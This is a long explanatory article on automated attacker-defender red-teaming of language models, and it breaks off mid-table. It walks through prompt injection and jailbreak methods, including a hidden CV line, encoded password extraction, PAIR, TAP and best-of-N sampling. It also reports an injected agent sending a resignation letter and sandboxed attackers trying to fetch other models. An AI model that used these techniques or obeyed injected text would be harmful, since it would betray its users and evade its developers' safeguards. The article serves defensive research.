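# Automated red-teaming of language models through attacker-defender games, and whether the resulting patches hold

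## What the game is and what it is meant to find out

Automated red-teaming uses one language model to search for inputs that make another break its rules. Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and they now answer questions, write code and act for people in their inboxes and browsers. Developers train them to refuse some requests and to keep to the task they were given. An attacker-defender game tests how well that training resists attacks and tries to improve it. The attacker searches for inputs that get past the safeguards, the defender changes the safeguards to stop what the attacker found, and the attacker searches again. The result is hard to interpret because, after ten rounds, the defended system may resist attacks in general or only the kinds this attacker tends to use.

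### How an application is put together

The input to an application built on a language model usually starts with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, such as to answer questions about train times but not discuss refunds. The user's message comes next. Many applications also give the model tools, such as web search or access to a mailbox, whose results are added to the input. Some developers add a guard, a separate classifier that checks the input or output and blocks anything suspect. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences into input checks, measures inside the model (the system prompt or further training) and output checks. Input and output checks normally replace the reply with a refusal message, so a block is easy to see, but measures inside the model change the reply itself, which can make it difficult to tell whether they have caught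 an attack.

All of this text reaches the model as one stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine cannot treat the text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such second channel. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as data.

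Developers can make the confusion rarer by putting tags around outside text, or by training the model to give the system prompt priority over the user and the user priority over a web page. Such training makes the model more likely to follow the right instruction but doesn't guarantee it, so David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem entirely. A corrected line of code can close a hole in ordinary software for good, but a repair to a language model usually just changes how likely an attack is to succeed, so someone has to measure by how much and against which attackers.

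### The words for attacks and repairs

David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter's application that instructs a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction, one that neither the developer nor the recruiter authorised. This injection is indirect because the candidate never talks to the model, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types into the conversation.

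A jailbreak instead aims to get help that the model was trained to refuse. Suppose a homework tutor is trained not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks for a scene in which a character reads her finished essay aloud, and the tutor writes the essay. The request comes from the user, and no third party has supplied instructions. Usage varies. Pfister and colleagues count jailbreaks among direct "prompt attacks", and some authors use "prompt injection" only for indirect attacks.

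An attack becomes an exploit once someone confirms that it works against a particular defence. The hidden line in the CV becomes an exploit once it gets a weak application onto the interview list. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether this happened. For the CV, a short program could submit the document with and without the line and compare the scores. A patch is any change the defender makes to stop known exploits, such as a new sentence in the system prompt telling the model to treat everything in a CV as material for scoring. A guard could also stop them by setting aside any CV with text that seems to address the model. David C warns against the crudest version, a list of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword the same request endlessly.

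### One round, start to finish

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a game built around a commercial browser in which an agent reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attacks succeeded.

The attacker proposes an injection, such as an email with instructions hidden in it. A simulator then predicts how the target would respond if it came across the email during an ordinary task, and returns a full record of the target's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the email and runs the simulation again, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. In the case OpenAI published, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the planted email, treated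 its instructions as genuine, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. A judge can easily score this attack by checking whether the letter was sent.

To patch the agent, OpenAI trains new versions of it against the attacks that currently defeat it, and uses the same records to improve the monitoring and safety instructions around the model. It shipped one of these retrained versions to all users of the browser. The attacker then targets the new version in the next round.

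OpenAI lets its automated attacker see the target model's private reasoning, which the company does not show to outsiders, to help it find vulnerabilities before anyone else does. Outside attackers don't have this access, so a patch based on the automated attacker's discoveries may or may not work against the attacks they find.

### From human testers to repeated rounds

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to US military simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. People first red-teamed language models by writing test inputs by hand, which is expensive and misses problems. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse, but still had to withdraw it in 2016 after users provoked it into posting racist tweets.

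In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for another, a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model, and a classifier to flag the offensive answers. Half a million questions, written without any examples to follow, drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the question-writer by reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because the model kept repeating one approach that worked. Human testers tended to target different weaknesses. Of the questions that paid testers had written for an earlier dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine-written ones. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of testing complement each other.

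People still took part in red-teaming. Later in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues) released 38,961 attacks from a large human red-teaming effort. It found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they grew larger, while the other types tested showed no such trend.

A single search of this kind yields a list of failures. The game starts when someone fixes them and has the attacker search again, as OpenAI does with its browser. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran the most thorough version so far in *GPT-Red* (2026). They trained the attacker and defenders at the same time, and the attacker's success dipped whenever a defender learned to resist its current method of attack.

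### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate. In *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test suite for automated red-teaming, this is the percentage of test cases that a judge marks as bringing out the forbidden behaviour. *HarmBench* assumes that the target model always gives the same answer to the same input. Most deployed models have some randomness in their replies, so an attack that fails once may work on another try, and the rate means little without the number of tries the attacker had.

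Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, the probability that 100 in a row all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. In general, an attack with success probability p succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The failure rate of a defence therefore depends on how many tries the attacker gets, and in this example it is 1% for one try and about 63% for 100.

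Published comparisons have tripped over this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, the 31% from a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try grows to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 plain requests from another study, with no jailbreak whatever, and put each to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a very random setting. For 83% of them the judge marked at least one answer as a success. (Many of the 160 were barely harmful, by the researchers' own account, which makes that figure look worse than it is.)

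Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can mislead, and the success rate over many attempts has to be measured. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injections got past that model, released in November 2025, 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some cases are more vulnerable than others. If attempts succeed 2% of the time on half the cases and never on the other half, the average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts break only about 43% of the cases instead of 63%. An attacker that learns from its failures pushes the success rate up instead, because its later attempts are better than its first.

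The choice of measure matters as much. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With guards that look for injected instructions, these figures fell to 2.05% and 18. The guards thus cut the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios with at least one success by less than half. The setting can matter more than either. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, withstood all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt.

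Then there is the judge, which makes mistakes of its own. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes that the judge recognises) × a + (share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but the mix of false positives and false negatives differs, so the measured failure rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. False positives are the errors to watch after a patch, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will produce a measured attack success rate of 2% even if nobody has broken the defence.

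### Four things "the patch works" can mean

A defender who has patched an exploit and watched the success rate fall may be claiming any of the following.

1. The patch stops the recorded attacks. Sending the old attacks again, word for word, settles this (a replay test).
2. It stops a fresh search by the same attacker, which now knows that its old methods fail and can look for new ones (an adaptive test).
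3. It stops a different attacker: another model, or a person with other habits and other knowledge.
4. It reduces real misuse, by people whose aims, patience and access no test has fixed in advance.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next. The gap between the first claim and the others can be very wide. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a US government test of an agent that resisted older attacks well. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest newly written one succeeded 81% of the time. The claims also can't be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. Outsiders usually get fewer tries than a laboratory's attacker and run some risk of detection, so real misuse may be rarer than a harsh test suggests. But they may also attack through a document or tool that nobody thought to test.

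A defence can also meet all four claims and still be worthless. Pfister and colleagues point out that the surest way to stop every attack is to block every input, which makes the application unusable. A less extreme patch can still cause over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. For example, the guard that sets aside manipulative CVs may also set aside an honest application from someone who writes about language models for a living. Reports should therefore give both the attack success rate after a patch and the share of ordinary requests that still get a proper answer.

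## Rules and defence levels in the Gandalf password game

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a secret password. Lakera, a company that sells security software for AI applications, developed it from an internal hackathon and opened it to the public in May 2023. Within about three weeks, more than 200,000 people had sent it nearly nine million messages. The game is useful for studying attack and defence because success is easy to check. A player moves up a level by entering the right password, whereas in most red-teaming someone has to judge whether an answer was harmful enough to count.

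### The seven original levels

Every level has a system prompt, and later levels add a guard on the player's message and a guard on the model's reply. At level 1, the system prompt contains the password but doesn't tell the model to protect it. At level 2, it also tells the model not to reveal the password under any circumstances. Asking directly no longer works, but players got the password by claiming to be an administrator or by offering a wrong guess that the model corrected.

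Level 3 keeps this prompt and adds a program that searches the reply for the password and withholds any reply containing it. The program finds only the exact word, so players asked for it in an altered form, for example with its letters separated. Better search rules would catch some of these forms but could never cover every way of encoding a word. Level 4 therefore gives the player's message and the reply to a second language model and asks whether the exchange gives the password away. Lakera calls this one of the hardest levels. Players beat it with descriptions that never used the word, or by collecting the password in pieces across several replies, because the second model saw only one exchange at a time.

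Levels 5 and 6 check the player's message but not the model's reply. Level 5 blocks messages that contain "password" or "secret", but players can get around this filter by writing in another language. Level 6 uses a second model to judge whether the message relates to the password. It was easier than Lakera had expected, and most of the methods that worked on level 4 also worked on it, so higher levels aren't always harder. Level 7 combines the defences of levels 3, 4 and 6, and only 8% of users got past it.

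### When players write the defences too

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players write the defences as well as the attacks. Each player has a virtual bank account and protects it with an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. An attacker submits a text without seeing any of these, and the game places it between the two instructions. If the model replies "access granted", the attacker takes part of the balance. Otherwise the defender earns a small reward. An attacker can trick the model into granting access directly (hijacking) or get it to reveal the access code and then enter it (extraction).

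The access code keeps players from winning with a defence that refuses everything. Before the game accepts a new defence, it submits the owner's code, and the model has to answer "access granted". This test is less demanding than a real application, since the defence only has to handle one legitimate input.

The first data release contained 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Successful attacks spread quickly among players. Over nine weeks, players moved from direct requests to one particular role-play, and then to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the game, handled badly, so a defence that did well in any one week had faced a fairly narrow range of attacks. Leading players also kept reusing the same attacks on weak accounts, so Toyer and colleagues added restrictions for attacks on lower-ranked players, such as a ban on vowels.

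The game showed players the full text of every attack on their account so that they could repair their defences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, examined 563,349 attack records. Owners of breached accounts who came back within a week changed their defence in 78% of cases. Attacks from the same family, meaning near-copies of one text, then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to that family's results against other players. The figure is therefore closer to the result of a replay test than to that of a fresh search.

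Players also copied attacks that had worked against them. Within a week, they used against other players 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had never received. Anyone who replaces the players with models has to decide whether a model that plays both attacker and defender may reuse attacks in this way.

### A randomised version of the game

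A player who reaches level 6 of the original Gandalf has already beaten five other levels, so pass rates at different levels describe different groups of people. To compare defences more fairly, Pfister and colleagues at Lakera rebuilt the game as a randomised experiment. Each player attacked one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) set up to do one of three tasks, and played the three middle levels in random order. In October and early November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts, and the researchers released these as a dataset.

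The Gandalf threat model has three parties. The developer chooses the defence, the attacker tries to break it, and the ordinary user wants the application to work. Attackers and users both have sessions of one or more messages, and see each reply before writing the next. The attacker can send messages but cannot see inside the model.

In an attacker's session, let B_A be 1 if the defence stops every attempt and 0 if one succeeds. In a user's session, let B_U be 1 if the defence blocks at least one request and 0 if it blocks none. The attacker failure rate (AFR) and the session completion rate (SCR) are then

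AFR = P(B_A = 1)

SCR = P(B_U = 0)

and the corresponding shares of recorded sessions serve as estimates. Developer utility combines security, Q, with usefulness to honest users, R:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Pfister and colleagues use AFR for Q and SCR for R. The developer sets the weight λ between 0 and 1, according to how much a blocked customer matters compared with a successful attack. A defence that blocks everything has an AFR of 1 and an SCR of 0, so it scores 1 − λ.

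The table shows the results for GPT-4 as a general assistant. The ordinary prompts are 1,000 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The borderline prompts are 60 legitimate requests that the researchers wrote to set off the defences, such as a pupil's question about a cipher.

| Level | Defence | Attacker sessions that failed | Ordinary prompts wrongly refused | Borderline prompts wrongly refused |
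|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 11% | – | – |
| B | One-sentence instruction | 20% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| C1 | B plus a word check on message and reply | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| C2 | B plus a second model as checker | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| C3 | Long instruction with examples | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| D | C1, C2 and C3 combined | 78% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Level D includes everything in C3, yet a larger share of attackers beat it. This is probably a selection effect, since only players who had beaten all three C levels reached D. Pfister and colleagues report that, across the three models, 2.9% of the players who reached D in this setup beat it. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table unless many of those players never sent the level a prompt.

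The table doesn't show which type of defence is best either. The researchers put more work into the long instruction than into the model checker, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about the types. AFR also depends on the players' patience, since a session ends when the player wins or gives up. Successful attackers needed 4.7 prompts on average at level B and 33.9 at level C3.

### Narrow tasks, layers and blocked sessions

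The three tasks were used to test whether a narrower application is easier to defend. The model was either a general assistant, a chatbot that discussed only wizards, or a summariser that received the player's message as text to summarise. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the assistant, 1.37 against the wizard chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser. The order was the same for the other two models.

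Some of this effect probably comes from the prompts. At level B, the assistant's prompt had one sentence telling it to keep the password secret, while the summariser's had three worked examples, one of which showed how to respond to a question about the password. Narrowing the task also changed which attacks worked. Telling the model to disregard its instructions helped much more against the summariser than against the assistant, where players did better with requests for hints or fiction.

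Layering is harder to assess because the benefit depends on how much the layers overlap. Suppose filter A stops 90% of attacks and blocks 1% of honest users, filter B stops 80% and blocks 2%, and the application refuses anything either filter flags. If the filters work independently, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of attacks get through, and the application blocks 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 3% of honest users. If B catches only attacks that A also catches, 10% still get through, the same as with A alone.

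With λ = 0.5, filter A alone gives a developer utility of 0.945. Adding filter B raises this to 0.975 if B is independent of A, but lowers it to 0.935 if B is redundant, because B then blocks more users without adding security. The developer can't tell which case applies from the filters' separate success rates, and has to run both filters on the same attacks to find out.

Pfister and colleagues sent the last prompt of each session to all three C levels, leaving out prompts that level B already stopped. At least one defence blocked 87% of these attacks, but all three blocked only 14.5%. A strict rule, which refuses whatever any defence flags, let 62% of the borderline requests through. A lenient rule, which refuses only when all three agree, let 99% through but stopped just 15% of attacks. With λ = 0.5 the strict rule scores higher (0.75 against 0.57), and with λ = 0.75 the lenient one does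 (0.78 against 0.68). A search through all 256 ways of combining three yes-or-no verdicts found rules that beat both, scoring 0.79 and 0.85 respectively.

Some attackers still got past all three defences, but many of them had triggered a defence earlier in the session. Pfister and colleagues therefore tested a rule that ends the session after a set number of flagged messages. With a limit of three, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all three defences.

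The cost depends heavily on who the honest users are. If a defence wrongly flags each request with probability p, independently of the others, a user with L requests stays below a limit of T flags with probability

Σ C(L, k) p^k (1 − p)^(L − k), summed over k from 0 to T − 1.

With ten requests, a limit of three and the table's figures for level D, a user with ordinary requests (p = 0.019) finishes 99.9% of the time, and a user with borderline requests (p = 0.263) only about 49% of the time. Real requests aren't independent, since someone who asks one question about ciphers may well ask several. The rule also depends on an attacker being unable to open a new session.

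None of these measures detects an answer that gets worse without being refused. When Pfister and colleagues compared defended and undefended models, the long instruction in C3 cut the median length of GPT-4's replies by about 15% and also changed their content. The one-sentence instruction cut the length by about 2%. C3 wrongly refused only 0.2% of ordinary prompts, so it appears to do almost no harm to usability when judged by session completion rate. Shorter answers aren't always worse, but a developer who counts only refusals would miss the change.

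### Models on both sides

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) replaced Gandalf's players with models. GPT-4o-mini guarded the password, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the attackers as short programs, each with a message to send and a function that worked out a guess from the reply. Each game had one message, one reply and one guess, and the attacker won only if the guess matched the password. Each new attacker played ten games against each of seven levels modelled on Lakera's, and Claude used the results to write further attackers.

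The strongest of three search methods produced attackers that won every game at levels 1, 2 and 5, 90% at level 6, 70% at levels 3 and 4, and none at level 7 (medians over four runs). Without feedback on its results, Claude produced attackers that won 15% of games at levels 3 and 4 and none at higher levels.

Level 7 held because a method that got past one kind of guard left the attacker exposed to the other. An attacker had to ask for the password in coded form to get past an output guard, but an input guard could recognise such a request. Attackers that disguised the request got past the input guards, but the reply then contained the password in plain text, which an output guard could detect. Human players did beat Lakera's own level 7, but they could send unlimited messages.

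Claude then wrote new defenders, each of which had to answer six harmless questions before it could take part. Within ten rounds, they stopped all 18 attackers the researchers had picked from the earlier runs. Dharna and colleagues conclude that automated play would probably fix vulnerabilities as soon as they're found, but a replay test against earlier attackers isn't enough evidence for that.

The six questions, on subjects such as Los Angeles traffic, were also a weak test of usefulness. One defender printed in the paper withholds any reply that contains two neighbouring letters of the password. With the password PLANET, it would block every reply containing "an", and so nearly all English prose. If this defender passed, as the rules required, the test was far too lenient.

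Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game for much longer in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both sides with its built-in safety filters off. The target's system prompt held three secrets, and the attacker sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds, building on its most successful messages. None of the defences had broken completely after 25 rounds. In the longer runs, input screening failed after 39 rounds, security rules in the system prompt after 49, and tags around the user's text after 84. Labels giving the system prompt priority lasted 247 rounds, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt lasted 277.

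Combining all these defences worked far better than using any one of them. The combination leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, and its highest leak score was 0.10, compared with 0.30 for a single complete secret. There were no leaks when an output filter was added to the combination or used alone, and each setup was tested in three runs of 5,000 attacks. The paper gives the total as 15,000, but six such runs make 30,000. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, conclude that only the output filter is reliable.

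### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The output filter's perfect record is largely due to how the judge detected leaks. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the judge searched replies for the same sort of text, so a reply that got past the filter had almost no chance of counting as a leak. Both would have missed a secret given away in coded form. The attacker also had little reason to ask for coded replies, because it learned from the judge's scores, which would not have rewarded them. Gandalf's level 3 uses much the same filter, and Dharna and colleagues' attackers beat it in 70% of games by getting the model to encode the password and then decoding it.

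An exact match can also flag a leak where there is none. One password in the randomised game was "impeccable", an ordinary word that a model may use to describe a band's live shows. With GPT-4 at level C3, 5.0% of replies to harmless prompts contained the word in its ordinary sense. The system prompt gave the password in capitals, so Pfister and colleagues used capitalisation to tell leaks from ordinary uses. A judge could instead send the same message to a copy of the target with a different password and check whether the reply changes to match the new password.

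Asking the attacker for the password avoids most of these problems. A Gandalf player who receives an encoded or partial answer has to work out the word and enter it, so the game counts leaks that a text search would miss. When Pfister and colleagues later re-sent old prompts automatically, no player was there to decode the replies, so they counted refusals instead, using a list of typical phrases. The 13% of attacks recorded as getting past all three defences in the layering test are therefore those that drew no recognised refusal, and some of the replies may have revealed nothing about the password.

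An attacker that is allowed to guess may win by luck. If the passwords come from a list of 5,000 words and the attacker can try 500 of them, it has a 10% chance of winning without learning anything from the target. Allowing only one guess per game and repeating the attack with a new password removes nearly all of this luck, because the chance of two correct blind guesses in a row is one in 25 million.

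A strict rule can also count effective attacks as failures. In Tensor Trust, an attack succeeds only if the whole reply is "access granted", so a reply that adds a friendly offer of help counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues had an assistant rate 104 of these near-misses without seeing how the game had scored them. The assistant rated 69% as granting access and another 29% as partly granting it. The strict rule is right if a program opens the account only on the exact phrase, but if a member of staff reads the reply and acts on it, most of these near-misses should count as successes.

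A second language model can recognise hints and unusual encodings, but it misses some leaks and flags some harmless replies. Toyer and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a detector of indirect leaks on a small dataset, half of it real leaks. It found 84% of the leaks, and 97% of the replies it flagged were leaks. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of harmless replies. If only 1% of replies contained a leak, as might happen after a good patch, then at the same rates GPT-4 would find 84 of the 100 leaks in 10,000 replies and raise about 257 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

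A model judge also reads text that the attacker has influenced, so an attack may work on the judge as well as the target. The risk is probably greatest when both are the same model, as with the checker at level C2. With GPT-3.5, that checker helped little, and attackers failed in only 15% of sessions. Pfister and colleagues suggest that the target and its checker were vulnerable to the same attacks, and that the examples in the checker's prompt didn't help it much against unfamiliar attacks. The safest arrangement is to use a different model to flag suspicious replies, show it the whole session so that it can combine partial leaks, and count a success only when the attacker produces the password.

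### Setting the rules for a simulation

The rules suggested here are an illustration that draws on these games, and no published simulation uses all of them.

The attacker, the target and the judge should be separate models, and the target should stay the same while the defences change. Deep and colleagues also ran games in which one model played both attacker and target, with no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest leak score. Claude may have been a harder target or a weaker attacker. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing every attacker against every target.

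The attacker should see what a real one would see, usually the replies and any refusal messages. Lakera's players could also tell which guard had caught them, because the guards' refusal messages differed. Deep and colleagues' attacker received a score for each reply, and a high score meant it had found genuine secrets. Such scores speed up the search, but a real attacker would have to try a stolen credential to find out whether it works. A builder who wants a harsher test can reveal more, as long as they disclose this with the results.

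The query budget limits how many messages the attacker may send to the target, with failed ones included. The human results help to set it. At level C3 with GPT-4, successful players needed 33.9 prompts on average, so a budget of 20 could make the level look much safer than it is. The organisers of a contest for human teams split the attack phase in two, as *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) explains. Teams first explored the defences in a reconnaissance stage. In the evaluation stage the secret was fixed, the number of messages was limited, and teams scored best by extracting the most secrets in the fewest attempts. A simulation could use the same split to separate the cost of finding an exploit from its reliability. (How the attacker spends its budget is the subject of the next section.)

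A level counts as beaten once an exploit works again on new passwords. The repeat matters because the ten games Dharna and colleagues used leave a lot to chance. An attack that works 30% of the time will win at least five games out of ten about 15% of the time, so around 45 out of 300 such attacks would appear to work at least half the time. Fifty more games with new passwords would expose nearly all of them. The right threshold depends on the secret. A password that never changes is lost after one leak, so even an exploit that works 5% of the time beats the level.

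The rules must also define what makes an attack invalid. Some Tensor Trust defenders found a string that could make the model's interface return an error, which stopped attackers from submitting anything. A simulation should discard such games, because counting them as successful defences would reward defenders for a software fault. In Dharna and colleagues' game, some attackers tried to download other models to help them, but the sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) blocked the attempt. Such outside help may be realistic, but the builder should decide in advance whether to allow it.

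When the attacker beats a level, a model writes a harder one, usually after reading the exploits that worked. The new level must first stop those exploits and still answer honest requests. Six questions are too few to check that it answers honest requests, since a defence that blocks a fifth of them would still answer all six 26% of the time. A defence must answer about 300 honest requests without blocking any to show, with 95% confidence, that it blocks fewer than 1% of such requests. Questions about Los Angeles traffic don't test the defences, so some of the 300 should be borderline requests like those in the randomised game, with their results reported separately.

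The builder should also check that the level can be won. With the defences off, the target should reveal the correct password when asked. For three weeks of the randomised experiment, the long instruction in C3 contained a wrong password next to the real one, so a player who extracted the wrong one would have gained nothing. With the defences on, a harmless sentence should reach the attacker unchanged, because a filter that blocks every reply would also leave the level unbeaten.

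The last condition is that the new level must be harder than the old one. The attacker gets a fresh search with the same budget as before, and the new level passes if the attacker fails more often or needs more messages. The same attacker should also be tested again on the old level. Otherwise, an attacker that has improved over earlier rounds could make a stronger defence look weaker, through the same selection effect that made level D look weaker than C3.

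## Choosing how the attacker searches for exploits

An attacker limited to 500 messages can send 500 unrelated prompts or keep revising one prompt. Search methods differ in how the attacker uses the judge's score for each reply and in how much access to the target it needs.

An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's replies, like a player of Gandalf. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's weights, so it can calculate how swapping one word would change the probability of a given reply. Outsiders have white-box access only to models whose weights are public. A developer always has it for its own model, so it can run searches that most real attackers can't.

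Most of the basic methods date from 2023 and 2024. The models they broke are now several generations behind, so the old success rates are mainly useful for comparing methods.

### Independent sampling

The simplest search is best-of-N. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took a harmful request, randomly changed its capitals and spelling, sent it to the target and had a judge classify the reply. They repeated this with new random changes until one attempt succeeded or N attempts had failed. The attacker needs only black-box access and doesn't use failed attempts to choose later prompts, so it can send all N at once.

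A single unaltered attempt at each of 159 harmful requests succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. A run of 100 attempts against GPT-4o succeeded on half the requests and cost $9. Hughes and colleagues read every reply that the judge had flagged, because even rare false positives accumulate over 10,000 attempts.

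They also found a regular relation between the success rate and the number of attempts:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

When the success rate is high, each doubling of the number of attempts shrinks the share of requests for which no attempt has worked by about the same factor. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

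The curve probably has this shape because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones break early and leave the harder ones, so the unbroken share shrinks more slowly than the exponential fall expected for a single request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the result is a clean power law. Earlier work had also reported that the curve turns exponential at large N, which the paper finds consistent with the limited size of the datasets. Any set of 159 requests has a hardest one, and the curve has to bend once N is large enough that even that request is likely to break. It is therefore probably safe to forecast from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, but not to a million.

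A builder doesn't have to repeat the search for every value of N. If k of M stored attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random N of them include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes in 100 stored attempts, ten attempts succeed 19% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) pairs this with the expected number of queries to the first success, (M + 1)/(k + 1), which is about 34 here. Both figures assume that the attempts really differ. If the prompt never changes and the target always answers it the same way, 100 attempts are one attempt copied 100 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by N. In its main experiments the median was between 0.97 and 1.00.

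Exploits found by best-of-N often fail when reused. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got a harmful reply only about 20% of the time, so part of the original success was luck in the target's sampling. Random spelling changes also never produce a new pretext. Best-of-N needs far fewer attempts when it starts from a stronger prompt. Hughes and colleagues combined it with many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many examples of compliance before the request, and reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 274 attempts instead of 6,000.

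### Rewriting after each failure

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random changes with a second language model. Its method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), gives the attacker model an objective and a type of persuasion to try, such as role-play. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker gets back the prompt, the answer and the verdict, notes what to improve, and tries again. The attacker's context includes all its earlier attempts, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

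Chao and colleagues normally ran PAIR in 30 separate streams of three steps each, so it made at most 90 queries per request. It succeeded on 88 of 100 requests against Vicuna (an open model of the time), 48 against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2. The successful attacks on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average. If the 52 failed attacks each used all 90 queries, PAIR made about 121 queries per success when failures are included.

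Most of PAIR's successes came at the first or second step of a stream. Longer streams added little, and beyond 50 steps performance fell because the attacker began repeating itself. With its designers' settings, PAIR therefore succeeds more because a capable attacker model starts afresh 30 times than because it learns from failed attempts, which is how it resembles best-of-N.

The success rate also depends on which model is the attacker. When Vicuna was the target, GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of requests as the attacker, while the much smaller Vicuna succeeded on 78%. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training made GPT-3.5 a weaker attacker, so a builder should check that the attacker model isn't refusing to write attacks.

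### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which the attacker follows several revisions at once. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacker writes b revisions of every prompt it has kept.
2. An evaluator model deletes revisions that have drifted off the original request, before the target sees them.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
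4. Otherwise the attacker keeps the w highest-scoring prompts and starts the next round, up to a depth of d rounds.

PAIR is the special case of TAP with b = 1 and no pruning. On 50 requests to GPT-4o, TAP succeeded 94% of the time with an average of 16.2 queries, while PAIR succeeded 78% of the time with an average of 40.3. Mehrotra and colleagues also removed one part of TAP at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Removing branching cut success from 84% to 48%. Removing the off-topic check cut it to 72% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4. The check improves success as well as saving queries because off-topic prompts can otherwise fill the w places and push out all the useful ones.

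TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests against Llama 2 and 60% against Claude 3 Opus, where it needed 116 queries on average.

### A tree and plain sampling on the same budget

This example shows when the tree is worth the added complexity. The settings b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10 come from Mehrotra and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose the off-topic check deletes half the drafts and no attempt succeeds, so the search runs to the end.

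| Round | Drafts written | Sent to the target | Kept for the next round |
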